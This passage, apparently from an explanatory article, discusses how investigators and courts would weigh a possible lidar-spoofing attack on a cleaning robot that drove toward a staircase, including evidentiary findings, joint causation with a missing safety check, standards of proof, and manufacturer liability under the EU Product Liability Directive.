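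| Footage | Chance of showing an attacker | Probability of spoofing if nobody appears | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of every place from which someone could reach the lidar | 99% | 0.05% | Excluded, for practical purposes |
| View of most of those places | 60% | 2% | No evidence found |
| Overwritten before anyone copied it | 0% | 5% | Could not be determined |

An investigator can *exclude* an attack only with evidence that would almost certainly have revealed it had it happened. Complete raw lidar scans that match the room throughout the drift would also exclude lidar spoofing, but not a remote takeover or an adversarial object, so each kind of attack needs its own test.

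*No evidence found* means the investigator looked in places where an attack might have left traces and found none. The report should say what the search could have missed. *Could not be determined* means the necessary evidence doesn't exist or can't be obtained. Mayer's examples include expired cloud storage, encryption, damaged memory, a lack of legal authority and an uncooperative manufacturer.

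The 5% in the last row is low only because the prior was low. It would be wrong to report that an attack has been ruled out, since nobody has tested for an attacker. Finding an ordinary fault doesn't automatically rule out an attack either, because an accident can have both causes.

### When the attack and the design are both causes

The scrubber drove for 20 seconds on a lidar position that increasingly differed from the position calculated from its wheels. The gap grew by 10 cm per second, so a check that stopped the machine at a 50 cm gap would have done so after five seconds, about 2.5 m from the stairs. If the man on the gallery did spoof the lidar, the machine would have stayed on its route without the attack, and the check would have stopped it in time despite the attack. Both the attack and the missing check would then have caused the accident, and the missing barrier may have contributed.

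The exoskeleton investigators also found more than one cause. The suit had lost power, and the worker had ignored advice to take a break and broken a rule against working without a supervisor. Their recommendations covered both the machine and the working rules.

It is harder to decide whether the missing check was bad design. The maker can fairly say that no sensor resists every attack, and that the check would stop the scrubber whenever its wheels slipped on a wet floor. But the scrubber already has the sensors for the check, and the maker could limit the check to areas near stairs, where a needless stop does little harm.

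The difficulty of the attack also matters. If a strip of tape or an ordinary lamp can send a robot down a staircase, dirt or sunlight may do the same, so the robot was probably unsafe even without an attacker. That argument is much weaker when the attack needs a precisely timed laser and a skilled operator.

### How much proof is enough

The same evidence may be enough for one kind of proceeding and too weak for another. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that finding the "probable cause" of a crash is different from proving a crime.

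| Proceeding | Main question | Usual standard | Is 91% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inquiry | What happened, why, and how to prevent it? | Probable cause | Yes, if the report states the uncertainty |
| Civil claim | Who has to pay? | More likely than not in common-law countries, often a high degree of probability elsewhere | Yes under the first standard, perhaps under the second |
| Criminal trial | Is this person guilty? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Probably not by itself |

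Courts don't normally convert these standards into percentages, but doing so helps explain why they differ. If courts convicted people whenever the evidence made guilt 91% likely, about one in eleven of those convicted would be innocent. A prosecutor would also have to identify the man and prove what he intended. The footage shows him aiming a device but doesn't show whether it emitted anything, so the police would need to find and test it.

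A safety inquiry can act on a much lower probability of an attack. Even at 5%, it can recommend a barrier and a check on the lidar position, because both would also protect shoppers from ordinary faults.

### What the EU Product Liability Directive changes

The shopper may never find the man on the gallery, but she might be able to claim against the scrubber's maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software, even if they weren't at fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so a scrubber already in use falls under the older directive.

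National laws may differ in their details. By June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Baird (2026) found that most states were staying close to the directive's text but diverging on defences and on when a claimant's difficulties count as "excessive". Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

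Under European Union rules, the maker's liability to the injured person stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together caused the injury. The European Union's example is someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, not aiming light at a sensor, but the rule covers any "act or omission of a third party". The shopping centre's failure to put up a barrier would probably count as well. The maker may be able to recover money from the attacker or the centre under national law. A court can reduce the shopper's compensation if her own negligence contributed to the injury.

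The rule helps her only if the scrubber was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. The maker's best defence is therefore that even a well-designed scrubber would have failed under this attack. The manual's instruction about barriers may not be enough, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to prove, because researchers had already published this kind of attack.

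Once the shopper has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present technical data in an understandable form. Disclosure gives her a way to get the scrubber's logs that the Machinery Regulation does not. But the maker can disclose only what it has, which excludes any lidar scans the machine never stored. The maker can also ask for evidence that the shopper holds.

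**Presumed defects.** The shopper normally has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect in any of these situations, unless the maker proves otherwise:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to provide.
- The scrubber breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A missing log counts if the law required one.
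- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

The shopper could argue that a scrubber driving towards a staircase is an obvious malfunction. The maker could reply that a laser attack is neither foreseeable use nor an ordinary circumstance, and the directive doesn't settle that point.

If the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the shopper only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the perception model works. This could help her when investigators can't tell whether there was an attack, because her claim depends on the defect, not on who was on the gallery.

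### Who gains from blaming an attacker

The manager who blamed a hacker was also responsible for the missing barrier. If a court accepts that an attacker alone caused the accident, the centre may look less negligent. An employee who had taped over a sensor or skipped the maintenance would benefit in the same way, and an insurer might avoid paying if its policy excludes deliberate attacks.

Under the new directive, an attack doesn't excuse a defect, so the maker gains less from blaming an attacker than it might expect. It still has a reason to call the attack sophisticated, because that makes the scrubber's failure look unavoidable and protects its reputation. The shopper, by contrast, gains from blaming the design, because a maker can usually pay compensation and an unknown attacker can't.

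None of these motives makes a claim false. But the maker holds most of the data that could confirm or refute an attack on its machine, so the investigator should obtain that data before giving the maker's explanation much weight.
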